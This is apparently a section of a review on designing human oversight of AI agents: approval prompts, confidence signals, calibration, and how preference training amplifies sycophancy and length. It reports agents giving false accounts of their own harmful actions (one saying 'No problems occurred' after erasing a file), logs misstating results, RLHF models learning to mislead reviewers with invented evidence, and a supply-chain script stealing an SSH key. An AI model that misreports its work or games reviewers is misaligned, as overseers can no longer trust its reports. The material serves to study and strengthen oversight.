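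Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Reviewers approved 27 fewer unsafe requests with the log than with the bare prompt, and 10 fewer with the consequence screen than with the log. The second difference (7.9 percentage points after adjustment) could be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 8 points, a study would need roughly 450 unsafe requests per screen instead of 120, and more if one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

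The consequence screen also changed several things at once. It quoted the user's restriction at the top, put the exact pending action beside the file's history, showed their combined effect just above the buttons, and highlighted the events behind that effect. Even a clear result would not have shown which change helped.

When violations depended on several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files. There are too few cases to show that the one-sentence statement fails, but the result is a reason to test a step-by-step explanation.

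The researchers recruited unpaid volunteers through social media, who may differ from people who review actions for a living. The researchers also didn't preregister the analysis (publicly commit to a plan before seeing the data), which leaves more room for choices that happen to favour one screen. They describe the results as exploratory.

Real reviewers would also see far fewer unsafe requests. If 100 of 10,000 requests were unsafe and the raw percentages in the table carried over exactly, the consequence screen would stop about 8 more unsafe actions than the log would and block about 165 more harmless ones. The figure of 165 comes from a difference of just two approvals in the experiment, and the true difference may be zero, but the example shows why a team should measure both unsafe approvals and blocked harmless actions.

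### Faster checking and false confidence

Hossain and colleagues cite an earlier study as a warning that a display can help people find errors faster and also make them wrongly confident. That study, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), used Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising a web-browsing agent. The interface lists the agent's steps with short summaries and screenshots.

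The researchers first watched 12 employees of a large technology company use the interface. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Of 12 completed attempts, 10 gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find one, and only three of those participants noticed.

The researchers then tried three ways of summarising an agent's work. A flowchart showed the steps, a cited text linked its claims to screenshots, and a checklist set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the cited text and 65% with the checklist. Each design was tested on different tasks, so easier tasks may explain some of the gap. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. An agent can follow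 a sensible plan but carry out a step badly, and a flowchart may hide the mistake.

For the final experiment, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the checklist to the full list of steps and linked each entry to its evidence. Another 12 people judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
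| All answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when participants caught an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from participants rejecting two fewer right answers.

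The change in confidence ratings is more worrying. With the original display, people who missed an error were noticeably less confident than people who correctly accepted an answer, so a low rating was a useful warning. With the new display, the two groups were about equally confident. A manager who asked for a second check whenever a reviewer felt unsure would have lost most of that warning.

These results are less certain than Hossain and colleagues' citation suggests. The time saving is based on 26 caught errors, and its 95% confidence interval includes the possibility of no saving. The rise in false confidence is based on 22 missed errors, and its interval only just excludes zero. Participants could also search the web and redo the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays.

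The checklist itself may explain the extra confidence. The researchers gave a requirement a green tick whenever the agent reported completing it, so reviewers saw a tick even when the agent's report was wrong. The checklist made false claims easier to find, but it also made them look verified.

### The question beside the buttons

The question reviewers are asked also affects their judgments. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with a simple driving game. Participants learned its scoring rules, then watched pairs of short paths and chose between them.

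In one version of the game, each move subtracts 1 point, each coin adds 1 and reaching the goal adds 50. Suppose the vehicle is 5 moves from the goal. Path A goes 3 moves in the wrong direction and collects 2 coins, for a score of −1. Path B goes 3 moves straight towards the goal, for a score of −3.

A reward model can assume that people compare the points scored so far:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(points for A − points for B) = σ(2) = 88%.

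Or it can assume that they compare regret, which in this game is the number of points a path gives up compared with the best possible play. After path B, the vehicle can still finish with the best possible total of 45. After path A, it can finish with only 41, a regret of 4:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(regret of B − regret of A) = σ(−4) = 2%.

If a reviewer judges by regret but the training method assumes they judge by points, the model will learn the wrong preferences even from honest answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore tried rewording the question to bring people's answers closer to the method's assumption. One group saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", another saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?", and a control group saw "Which path do you prefer?"

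With only nine people in each group, both special questions moved answers in the intended direction, but the shifts were small and only the one for immediate outcomes was statistically significant. In a follow-up game with an element of chance, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where the vehicle ended up, including any luck. The question instead moved answers significantly towards judging the quality of the decisions. A team therefore can't assume that a question measures what its author intended.

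Displaying a number had a clearer effect. In another experiment, with about 40 people per group, some participants saw each path's points or regret displayed beside it. Nobody told them to use these figures, but their choices shifted significantly towards paths that did better on the figure they saw. A tool that prints a test score beside each program may also lead reviewers to judge by that score.

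The effect of a question's wording on reviewers isn't necessarily a bias. "Which answer is more accurate?" and "Which answer would you rather receive?" are both reasonable questions, but they measure different things. Problems arise when a team asks one and treats the results as answers to the other, or pools verdicts from both. When reviewers approve actions, "Continue?" prompts them to think about finishing the task, whereas "Does this action stay within your instructions?" states the judgement the team needs.

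### One approval prompt in four versions

The same choices arise in a single approval prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that wants to run "cargo build", an ordinary command for compiling a program. The project relies on outside code that contains a malicious script. When the command runs, the script reads the user's SSH key (a secret file for logging in to other computers) and changes the user's command-line settings. This table uses invented wording to show how a tool could present that request.

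| Version | Text on the screen | What the reviewer still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Raw command | "Run cargo build" | Any sign of what the command will do to files |
| Agent's summary | "Compile the project to check that my change works" | Effects that the agent doesn't know about or leaves out |
| Recorded effect | "Created one program. Tried to read your SSH key (blocked). Changed your command-line settings (not yet saved)." | The cause of each effect, and a way to check the claims |
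| Effect linked to evidence | The recorded effect, with links to the responsible script and the exact lines it changed. "Your instruction: change only this project. Network activity: not recorded." | Anything outside the record, which the screen now admits |

A raw command can also make a harmless action look complicated. In a real example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asked the coding agent Codex to replace one word in a file. The approval prompt showed a script with several commands and error checks, but the script only changed "hello" to "replaced".

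The agent's summary is easier to read than the raw command, and in the "cargo build" case it is honest. It explains the purpose of the action but can't include a script that the agent hasn't noticed, so a reviewer could reasonably approve the command and still lose the key.

Showing users a command's recorded effect requires a different procedure, because the effect can't be recorded until the command runs. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that lets the command run but holds back its changes until the user accepts them. The user can therefore see the changes before deciding whether to keep them. Reading a secret can't be undone, so the system asks for permission first. In tests with hidden side effects, agents that could see the recorded changes found and reversed the damage in 8 of 11 tasks. In the other three, the changes stayed on hold for the user to reject.

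Holding back works for files but not for a sent email or a payment. For these, the tool has to predict the effect from the exact message, recipient, attachment and attachment history, as the consequence screen does. It should also check the action again just before running it, because the approval no longer applies if the recipient has changed since the reviewer clicked "approve".

### Who should write the summary?

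The agent is the obvious choice to write the material under review, because it can state what it was trying to do. But it is also requesting permission, and the debate experiments suggest that a persuasive style can shift verdicts. Its account of its own actions may also be wrong. In one Magentic-UI session, the agent's log listed three items in a shopping cart that held two, and the participant believed the log.

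Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, of which 207 involved actual harm or a demonstrated attack. Where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases, acknowledged the harm in 21% and gave a false account in 11%. One agent said "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. These percentages cover only cases that went wrong, so they don't measure how often agents' summaries are false in general, but they do show that reviewers can't rely on an agent's summary to reveal harm.

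Asking a second AI to write the summary helps only if it has a better source than the agent's log. An AI that reads only the log will repeat the log's errors in different words. People can make the same mistake, as happened with the hand-made checklist in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' experiment.

An independent recorder avoids this by logging the actions the agent's tools carry out. Hossain and colleagues' version also tracks where each file's contents came from. If an agent creates a report after reading an invoice and a vendor's note, the recorder treats both as possible sources of the report. This can cause false alarms when the agent read a file but copied nothing from it, but it makes it harder to lose track of a sensitive source.

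Even a good recorder misses some unsafe actions. In a test on 120 unsafe actions, Hossain and colleagues' system flagged 107, reported insufficient evidence for 6 and missed 7. It also wrongly flagged 5 of 120 harmless actions. Of the 80 unsafe actions that depended on earlier steps, it flagged 69 when the records were complete and 51 when some were missing.

The 20 volunteers who used the consequence screen saw only correct statements, so the experiment doesn't show what reviewers do when a statement is wrong. Hossain and colleagues propose testing this next. Until somebody does, a team shouldn't assume that reviewers will open the links and notice the error. Many reviewers already approve nearly every prompt, and a tidy statement may give them another reason not to look further.

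The best prompt would probably quote the user's restriction word for word, take the effects from the recorder, and include the agent's explanation of its purpose, labelled as the agent's own. A reviewer can then see when the stated purpose and the recorded effect don't match.

### What a summary may leave out

A summary of a log can usually leave out repeated attempts, harmless page visits and routine reads of documentation, as long as the reviewer can open the full record with one click.

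A prompt should always state who receives data, what the action deletes or permanently changes, where sensitive material came from, and anything that relates to the user's stated limits. Fixed categories like these are safer than letting the author drop whatever wouldn't change the decision, because an author who has misunderstood the restriction will also misjudge which facts matter.

Some important facts never appear in a list of actions because they concern things the agent didn't do. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affected the price, and only two of the 12 participants noticed. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' later studies also wanted to know what the agent had searched for but not found, and which other sources it could have used. A summary should list assumptions that could change the answer and mark missing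 information as missing. For example, writing "Child's ticket: $20 (estimated, no price found)" instead of "Child's ticket: $20" adds only a few words, so the reviewer knows what to check.

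## Showing how confident the AI is

A note such as "estimated, no price found" gives a reviewer a reason to doubt one figure. A tool can also attach a confidence signal to a whole answer, such as "85%", "high confidence" or a green band. Designers hope that reviewers will accept answers when the signal is high and check them when it is low. This works only if the signal is usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones and the reviewer can do something useful when it is low.

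### Calibration and the Brier score

An AI is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. To calculate calibration error, researchers group answers by stated confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

The Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts, is the average of

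(c − y)²,

where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A wrong answer adds 0.81 to the total if the AI stated 90% confidence, and 0.36 if it stated 60%.

If the AI states the same confidence c for a group of answers and gets a share a of them right, that group's score has two parts:

(c − a)² + a(1 − a).

The first part measures miscalibration. The second part is small only if the answers in the group are almost all right or almost all wrong, so it depends on how well the signal separates right answers from wrong ones.

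Suppose an AI is right on 80% of items. If it states "80%" every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but a reviewer can't use that number to decide which items to check. Suppose the AI can also sort the items into a high-confidence group (70% of them), where it is right 90% of the time, and a low-confidence group, where it is right 57% of the time. The table compares three signals this AI could give. "Separation", which researchers call AUROC, is the chance that a random right answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. A separation of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

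| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for every item | 0 | 0.160 | 0.50 |
| 90% for the high group, 57% for the low group | 0 | 0.137 | 0.72 |
| 99% for the high group, 80% for the low group | 0.13 | 0.159 | 0.72 |

The last signal is badly overconfident, but a reviewer who has learned to check every "80%" item will find as many errors with it as with the calibrated version. Its Brier score is almost the same as the constant "80%" signal's, even though the constant signal doesn't help anyone find errors. A team choosing a signal should therefore also measure how well it separates wrong items from correct ones.

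### When taking over helps

Suppose the reviewer leaves the high group to the AI and answers the low group alone. A reviewer who is right on 70% of the low group raises overall accuracy to 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 70% = 84%. A reviewer who is right on only 55% of it gets 79.5%, slightly less than the AI alone. Showing the AI's confidence helps only if reviewers are better than the AI on the items where the AI is weak, and their average accuracy across all items doesn't show whether they are.

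*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues showed people how confident an AI was in its recommendations. People accepted confident recommendations more often than unconfident ones, but their decisions didn't improve, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations could make people accept more of an AI's recommendations without producing better results than displaying confidence alone.

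Even when people and AI have different strengths, the AI's confidence may be a poor guide to who is right. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) paired 23 experienced trivia players with 16 AI agents. The combined teams did better than either people or AI alone. But when the people and an agent disagreed, using the agent's stated confidence to choose between their answers was about as accurate as tossing a coin. On a question about which element is midway between boron and fluorine, one agent answered "carbon" with 93% confidence, while another correctly answered "nitrogen" with 87%.

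This is a harder test than separation across all items, because it excludes easy items, on which everyone agrees. It is also more relevant to a reviewer who has already formed a view. A team can run it by calculating separation only for items where the reviewer's independent answer differed from the AI's.

### Self-reported confidence and outside checks

Developers can get a confidence figure from the model itself by reading the probabilities it assigned to its output or by prompting it for one. Poelitz and colleagues compared these methods in a puzzle task where a person describes a piece and the AI has to pick it out. GPT-4.1 chose the right piece in 53% of 554 turns.

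| Source of the confidence figure | Average confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw probability of the chosen piece | 97% | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| The same probability, rescaled to fit the model's accuracy | 53% | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| The model's own estimate when asked | 55% | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.65 |

Rescaling removed the overconfidence but didn't improve separation. The differences in the last column are small enough to be due to chance. In further tests with three models, asking for an estimate also failed to reveal errors caused by look-alike pieces. Adding these pieces raised the error rate from 19% to 50%, but the models' stated uncertainty barely changed. The models often chose a look-alike and were almost as sure of it as they had been of the right piece.

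An outside check instead uses trusted answers to measure how often the AI was right on earlier items of the same type. The tool can then display "right in 160 of 200 checked cases like this". It should include the counts, because 160 out of 200 is consistent with a true accuracy of roughly 74% to 85%, while 16 out of 20 is consistent with 58% to 92%. The figure describes a type of item, so it can't show which answers within that type are wrong, and it goes out of date when the model or the work changes. Where possible, checking the individual item, such as by running a program's tests, avoids both problems.

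Teams can also combine the two sources by replacing each self-reported figure with the accuracy they have measured for answers with that figure. If answers marked "99%" are right 90% of the time, the tool displays "90%". This corrects the number but leaves the same wrong answers in the high-confidence group.

People may not know what a confidence figure measures. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users about confidence displays. Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to mean the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had "double-checked" its answer, so they didn't need to check it again. Writing "The model rates its own answer at 93%" would at least rule out that last interpretation.

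### Learning to correct a misleading signal

If an AI always exaggerates its confidence, reviewers might learn to discount it. Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this with 200 people in *Learning to Trust*. In each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots for a second, saw which colour an AI had picked as the most common and how confident it was, and judged whether the AI was right. They were told the answer immediately. There were actually equal numbers of dots in each colour, so participants could succeed only by learning what the confidence figures meant. The AI was right half the time.

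| AI's confidence | Best rule for the participant | Accuracy in the first 10 trials | Accuracy in the last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accept above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Accept above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Accept above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Accept below 50% | 42% | 69% |

People corrected for overconfident and underconfident signals, and by the end did as well as those who had the standard signal. The reversed signal was much harder to correct for. In that group, 44% of people didn't get above 60% accuracy in the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

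The experiment made learning unusually easy, though. An ideal participant could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time, which corresponds to a separation of about 0.99, while GPT-4.1's signals in the puzzle task reached only about 0.65. Participants also got feedback after every trial, whereas a reviewer who approves a wrong answer may never find out. The result suggests that reviewers can learn to correct for consistent exaggeration if they see whether the AI was right. It doesn't show that practice helps when a signal barely separates right answers from wrong ones, and reviewers would have to relearn the correction if a new model exaggerated by a different amount.

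### Whether calibration changes actions

Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tested whether people act differently when an AI's probabilities are better calibrated. In one experiment, 150 people saw rain forecasts and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people acted as loan officers and could revise their decisions after seeing the predicted chance of repayment.

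Calibration cut the average error in the probabilities from about 9 percentage points to 1 for rain, and from 6 to 1 for loans. It barely changed how closely people's actions followed the predictions or how much they said they trusted the model. But the original probabilities weren't far off, so the correction was modest. A larger correction, such as replacing "97%" with "53%" as rescaling did in the puzzle task, might well have a larger effect.

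Another adjustment did change what people did. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under risk, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. With the values that Nizri and colleagues used, a stated 90% feels like about 79%, and a stated 10% feels like about 17%. To compensate, the researchers raised the high calibrated probabilities and lowered the low ones. People's actions then followed the predictions more closely in both experiments, but their stated trust still didn't change.

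The researchers compared the methods by how closely people followed the predictions, which doesn't show whether people made better decisions. The adjustment also makes the displayed number deliberately wrong. The dot experiment suggests that reviewers who read "90%" on answers that are right 79% of the time will learn to discount the number if they see the outcomes. A review team would do better to display the accurate figure and explain it.

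### Hedged wording

A model can also express doubt in words, but the three models that Poelitz and colleagues tested seldom did, so a plainly worded answer doesn't mean that the model is sure. The models asked for clarification in 3.5% to 16.7% of turns when they received the puzzle as an image, and otherwise hedged less than 1% of the time.

To test whether hedges would help, the researchers showed 210 people recorded turns from the puzzle task. Participants played the person giving instructions and decided whether to accept the AI's move. The AI had chosen the wrong piece in about 64% of these turns.

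| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a precise description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| The description, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The description, with hedges wherever the model's own estimate was uncertain | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the puzzle board | 65% | 30% |

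The precise description helped even though it expressed no doubt, because people could compare it with what they had asked for. Hedges on wrong moves helped further, but the researchers used the correct answers to decide where to put them, and a real tool doesn't have those answers.

The hedges based on the model's own estimate are closer to what a tool could do, but they were badly placed. Of the moves they marked, 69% were wrong, barely more than the 64% of all moves that were wrong. People accepted right moves marked with these hedges 49% of the time, compared with 87% for people who saw the same descriptions without the hedges. The overall differences between people who saw these hedges and those who saw only descriptions could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't prove that badly placed hedges do harm, but it gives no reason to expect them to help.

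The exact wording used to express uncertainty can matter too. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites earlier work in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, while "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective.

### Certainty combined with explanations and evidence

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims. Each verdict came with a certainty percentage and two documents that participants could open. One group read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw only a sentence repeating the verdict and percentage. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

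Participants used 63% of the AI's high-certainty verdicts and 47% of its low-certainty ones. The researchers had chosen the claims so that high certainty was equally common for right and wrong verdicts, so favoring high-certainty verdicts couldn't help participants pick the right ones. They still used 73% of the right verdicts and only 36% of the wrong ones, probably by reading the documents, since they reported basing 68% of their decisions on the evidence and 31% on the AI's certainty.

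Neither kind of explanation clearly changed how often people used the AI's verdicts. But 83% of people without an explanation opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% of people given the two kinds of explanation. Reviewers who see a confidence figure beside a fluent explanation may likewise feel less need to look at the source.

The percentages were easy to misread. The AI judged one claim about windmills false "with 31% certainty". The researchers had calculated certainty from how evenly the model's probabilities were spread, so 31% wasn't the verdict's chance of being right. A reader who took it that way would think the claim was more likely true than false. A tool shouldn't use a percentage sign for a score like this.

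### Numbers, words, colours and highlights

In the largest comparison of formats, Warren, Eser and colleagues showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or a drug dose. Some people saw a "high" or "low" confidence label, and some saw the same information in a more prominent bubble. Others saw a percentage (85% or 30%), or a confident or doubtful sentence with source icons. On a five-point scale, people rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 on average when the chatbot's confidence was shown as high and 3.62 when it was shown as low. The format made no detectable difference to this gap.

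People trusted the chatbot slightly less when it showed its confidence as a percentage than as a label, although most of the eight interviewees had preferred percentages. The difference disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. The researchers showed high and low confidence equally often with right and wrong answers, so the experiment measures how much each format sways people but can't show which one helps them find errors.

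Highlighting uncertain passages could show reviewers exactly which words to check, but the results conflict. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) tested highlighting on a product comparison that the AI often got wrong. Without it, 26% of answers were right. The share rose to 53% when the tool highlighted only low-confidence information, and to 58% when it highlighted both high- and low-confidence information.

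Villavicencio and colleagues found no such benefit when 192 people answered eight difficult medical questions with an AI that was wrong on half of them. One group saw an overall uncertainty score, another saw a score for each step of the AI's reasoning, a third saw uncertain words shaded red, and a fourth saw no uncertainty information. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in every group, with no significant differences. People who saw shaded words agreed with the AI more often than those who saw no uncertainty information (73% against 67%), and the increase was about the same for right and wrong answers. The step-by-step scores didn't raise agreement, but people who saw them opened fewer links and searched the web less.

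The results likely conflict partly because of which words were marked. The medical study shaded each word according to its probability, which depends partly on how many other ways there are to phrase the same thing. A harmless synonym can therefore be shaded red while a false number stays white. The three displays also used different methods to estimate uncertainty, so the study can't separate the effect of the layout from the quality of the estimates.

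Highlighting the facts that support an answer can create the opposite problem. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked AI answers to arithmetic and reading questions. The highlights made checking faster but also made students more inclined to believe the answers were right.

**Confidence on request.** A button that reveals the confidence figure keeps the screen clear, but reviewers may not use it. In Warren, Eser and colleagues' survey of 1,000 American AI users, asking the AI for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways to check an answer, well behind searching online. Reading the AI's answer may also make people feel they don't need to ask for the figure. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) randomly assigned some people to receive AI advice on planning an event. The advice made them more confident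 in both the AI and themselves. People who relied on it tended to miss a key step that the researchers had removed from it.

| Display | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Allows exact cutoffs | Reviewers disagree about what it measures |
| Verbal phrase | Can explain what is uncertain | Small changes in wording change its effect |
| Colour band | Quick to read | Reviewers treat green as approved |
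| Highlighted passages | Point to a specific place to check | Marks in the wrong places draw attention away from errors |
| On request | Less clutter and less influence | Reviewers who need it don't ask |

Users' preferences are a poor basis for choosing how to show confidence. People in the product search study rated the version without highlighting best, at 4.2 against 3.7 for the version with the most accurate answers. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) also found that people viewed an AI more favourably without any added warning or highlighting. For most review work, the best choice is probably a short statement of what is uncertain and why, with a link to the evidence. A numerical confidence score is worth adding if the team has measured how it relates to accuracy.

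### How a threshold becomes a default

One person interviewed by Warren, Eser and colleagues said that confidence would help decide "how much research I should put in myself". If reviewers use a green confidence band this way, they will stop reading the green items and approve them by default.

Suppose the AI in the earlier example handles 10,000 items, and the tool colours the high group green. The 7,000 green items contain 700 errors, which is over a third of the AI's 2,000 errors. If reviewers skip these items, all 700 errors get through, and whoever chose the cutoff has in effect approved them. If an update then lowers the AI's accuracy on green items from 90% to 85%, another 350 errors get through with no visible change on the screen.

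A better cutoff depends on what an error costs. Let C be the cost of checking an item, H the harm from an error that gets through, and r the chance that the reviewer catches an error when checking. If checking never spoils a right answer, it is worthwhile when

(1 − c)rH > C, which is the same as c < 1 − C/(rH).

Suppose a check takes 2 minutes and the reviewer catches half of the errors. If an error wastes an hour, the team should check everything below about 93% confidence. If an error wastes only 10 minutes, the cutoff falls to 60%, so marking the same confidence range green won't suit every item.

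Calibration matters most for this calculation. A reviewer who wants to start with the most doubtful items needs only the right order, but a cutoff of 93% makes sense only if about 93% of the items given that score are correct. As with the bottom of a ranked list, the team should keep checking a random sample of green items.

### When to hide confidence

A team should hide a confidence signal that doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones on the team's own items, even if it does well on a general benchmark. In the turns that Poelitz and colleagues used for their hedging experiment, the model's confidence estimate had a separation of 0.5, compared with 0.65 across all turns.

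It also makes sense to hide the AI's confidence until reviewers have recorded their own answers, if the team needs those answers to be independent. A confidence score of 95% can influence reviewers even when the tool hides the AI's answer, because it suggests that the item is easy.

If reviewers are no better than the AI on low-confidence items, displaying its confidence only encourages them to replace the AI's answers with worse ones. The tool can still use the confidence signal without displaying it. In the take-over example, it could send the low-confidence group to a specialist who is right 70% of the time instead of a reviewer who is right 55% of the time, and the team would reach 84% accuracy.

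## How training can amplify presentation effects

If reviewers slightly prefer confident answers and a team trains the model on their verdicts, later reviewers will see more confident answers, whatever the display looks like. Changing a model that has learned to sound confident is harder than changing a confidence display, which a team can do in an afternoon.

The review tool controls where an answer appears and which button is preselected, while the model controls the answer's length, tone, order of points and expressed confidence. If the tool places answers at random, nothing the model writes can affect their position, so it can't learn to win by position. But random placement doesn't reduce any advantage that longer answers have.

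Developers have reasons to use presentation effects. Willison (2025) quotes a statement from Chatbot Arena's operators that Meta had submitted a version of Llama 4 "customized" to "optimize for human preference".

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Suppose a flattering answer beats an equally good plain one 55% of the time. In the reward formula, that is a score gap of ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.2. If training on that reward fully succeeds,

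new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(r/β),

where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the model's earlier behaviour. Suppose 10% of the model's answers were flattering before training, and the answers don't differ in any other way that affects the reward. With β = 1, the flattering share rises to 12%. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.1, it rises to 45%. The reviewers' preference is only 55 to 45 in both cases, but training applies it to every answer the model gives.

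A simpler way to use a reward model is to generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose each score is the sum of the answer's quality, with a standard deviation of 1, and the appeal of its presentation, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the two are independent, the variance of the score is 1² + 0.5² = 1.25, and presentation accounts for 0.25/1.25 = 20% of it. If both also follow bell curves, the highest-scoring of 16 answers is on average 1.97 points above the mean, and 0.39 of those points come from presentation.

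| Answers to choose from | Gain in judged score | From quality | From presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 16 | 1.97 | 1.58 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 |

As the number of answers grows, presentation's share stays at 20%, but its absolute size increases. Selection is still worthwhile here because it improves quality a lot. Choosing from 16 answers raises quality by 1.58 points, compared with 1.77 if the judge ignored presentation.

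Presentation matters more when reviewers see little difference in quality. If perceived quality has a standard deviation of 0.25 instead of 1, presentation accounts for 80% of the variance, and the highest-scoring of 16 answers gains 0.79 points of presentation and only 0.20 of quality. This could happen on easy questions, where every answer is good. It could also happen on hard ones, where reviewers can't tell which answers are right, and there it does more harm.

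Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version that doesn't need bell curves. Let g measure any trait of an answer, and let U be the share of the model's answers that score no higher than this one. Keeping the best of N answers changes the average of g by

N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)).

As N grows, U^(N−1) becomes tiny for all but the highest-scoring answers, so the result depends on how common the trait is among those answers. Flattery could increase even if flattering answers score worse on average, as long as a few of them score extremely well.

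Shapira and colleagues tested this on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of questions. Selecting the highest-scoring reply from increasingly large sets increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the others. Training on human preferences therefore doesn't necessarily make a model more likely to agree with the user on every question.

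They also suggest that the problem is worse when the person who asked the question judges the answers, because that person may share the mistake. Chatbot Arena and PRISM-X both work this way, but the study did not compare this arrangement with independent judges.

### Longer and more flattering models

PRISM-X shows how training on human preferences changed real models. Kirk and colleagues compared a generic model with two versions fine-tuned on preferences from the original PRISM study, one trained on everyone's preferences together and the other also adapted to each participant. A fourth model received a written profile of the user instead of extra training.

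The fine-tuned models' first replies averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for the model with a profile. Each extra 100 characters in a first reply was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being chosen. At that rate, the 49-character difference between the fine-tuned and generic models corresponds to about 1.25 times the odds. The model trained on everyone's preferences had 1.31 times the generic model's odds, so length could explain most of its advantage. Adjusting for length shrank that advantage considerably, but the model that adapted to each participant kept a significant lead.

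People may have chosen longer replies because they contained more useful information. Kirk and colleagues didn't vary length at random, so they can't tell whether people liked the length itself or what the extra words said.

GPT-5.4 also scored the replies for several traits on ten-point scales. The fine-tuned models scored 0.50 points higher for sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement), 0.63 higher for seeking a relationship with the user, and 0.46 higher for specificity. Among replies of equal length, each extra point of specificity was associated with 4.9 more points on the participants' 100-point rating scale, compared with 2.3 for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking. Multiplying these figures by the increases in trait scores suggests that training raised ratings by about 2.2 points through greater specificity, which is useful, and by about 1.1 points through greater sycophancy,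 which is worrying.

Replacing people with LLM judges wouldn't avoid these effects. Ten of the twelve judges that Mikhailov and colleagues tested favoured longer answers more often than people did. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared plain text with the same content in markdown, which adds headings, bullet points and bold type. Two people chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average across 30 pairs, while four of five LLM judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

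### When the judge cannot check the facts

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) suggested that RLHF could also make wrong answers more convincing. In the experiment, people checked work that a model produced before and after RLHF. They had three minutes to check an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to check a program.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
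|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, human judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passage questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. After training, the model argued for wrong answers more consistently and invented more plausible evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read but often passed the simple tests reviewers wrote.

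In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the original study's training setup. The code cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given the passage, so it could reward a persuasive argument but couldn't check it against the text.

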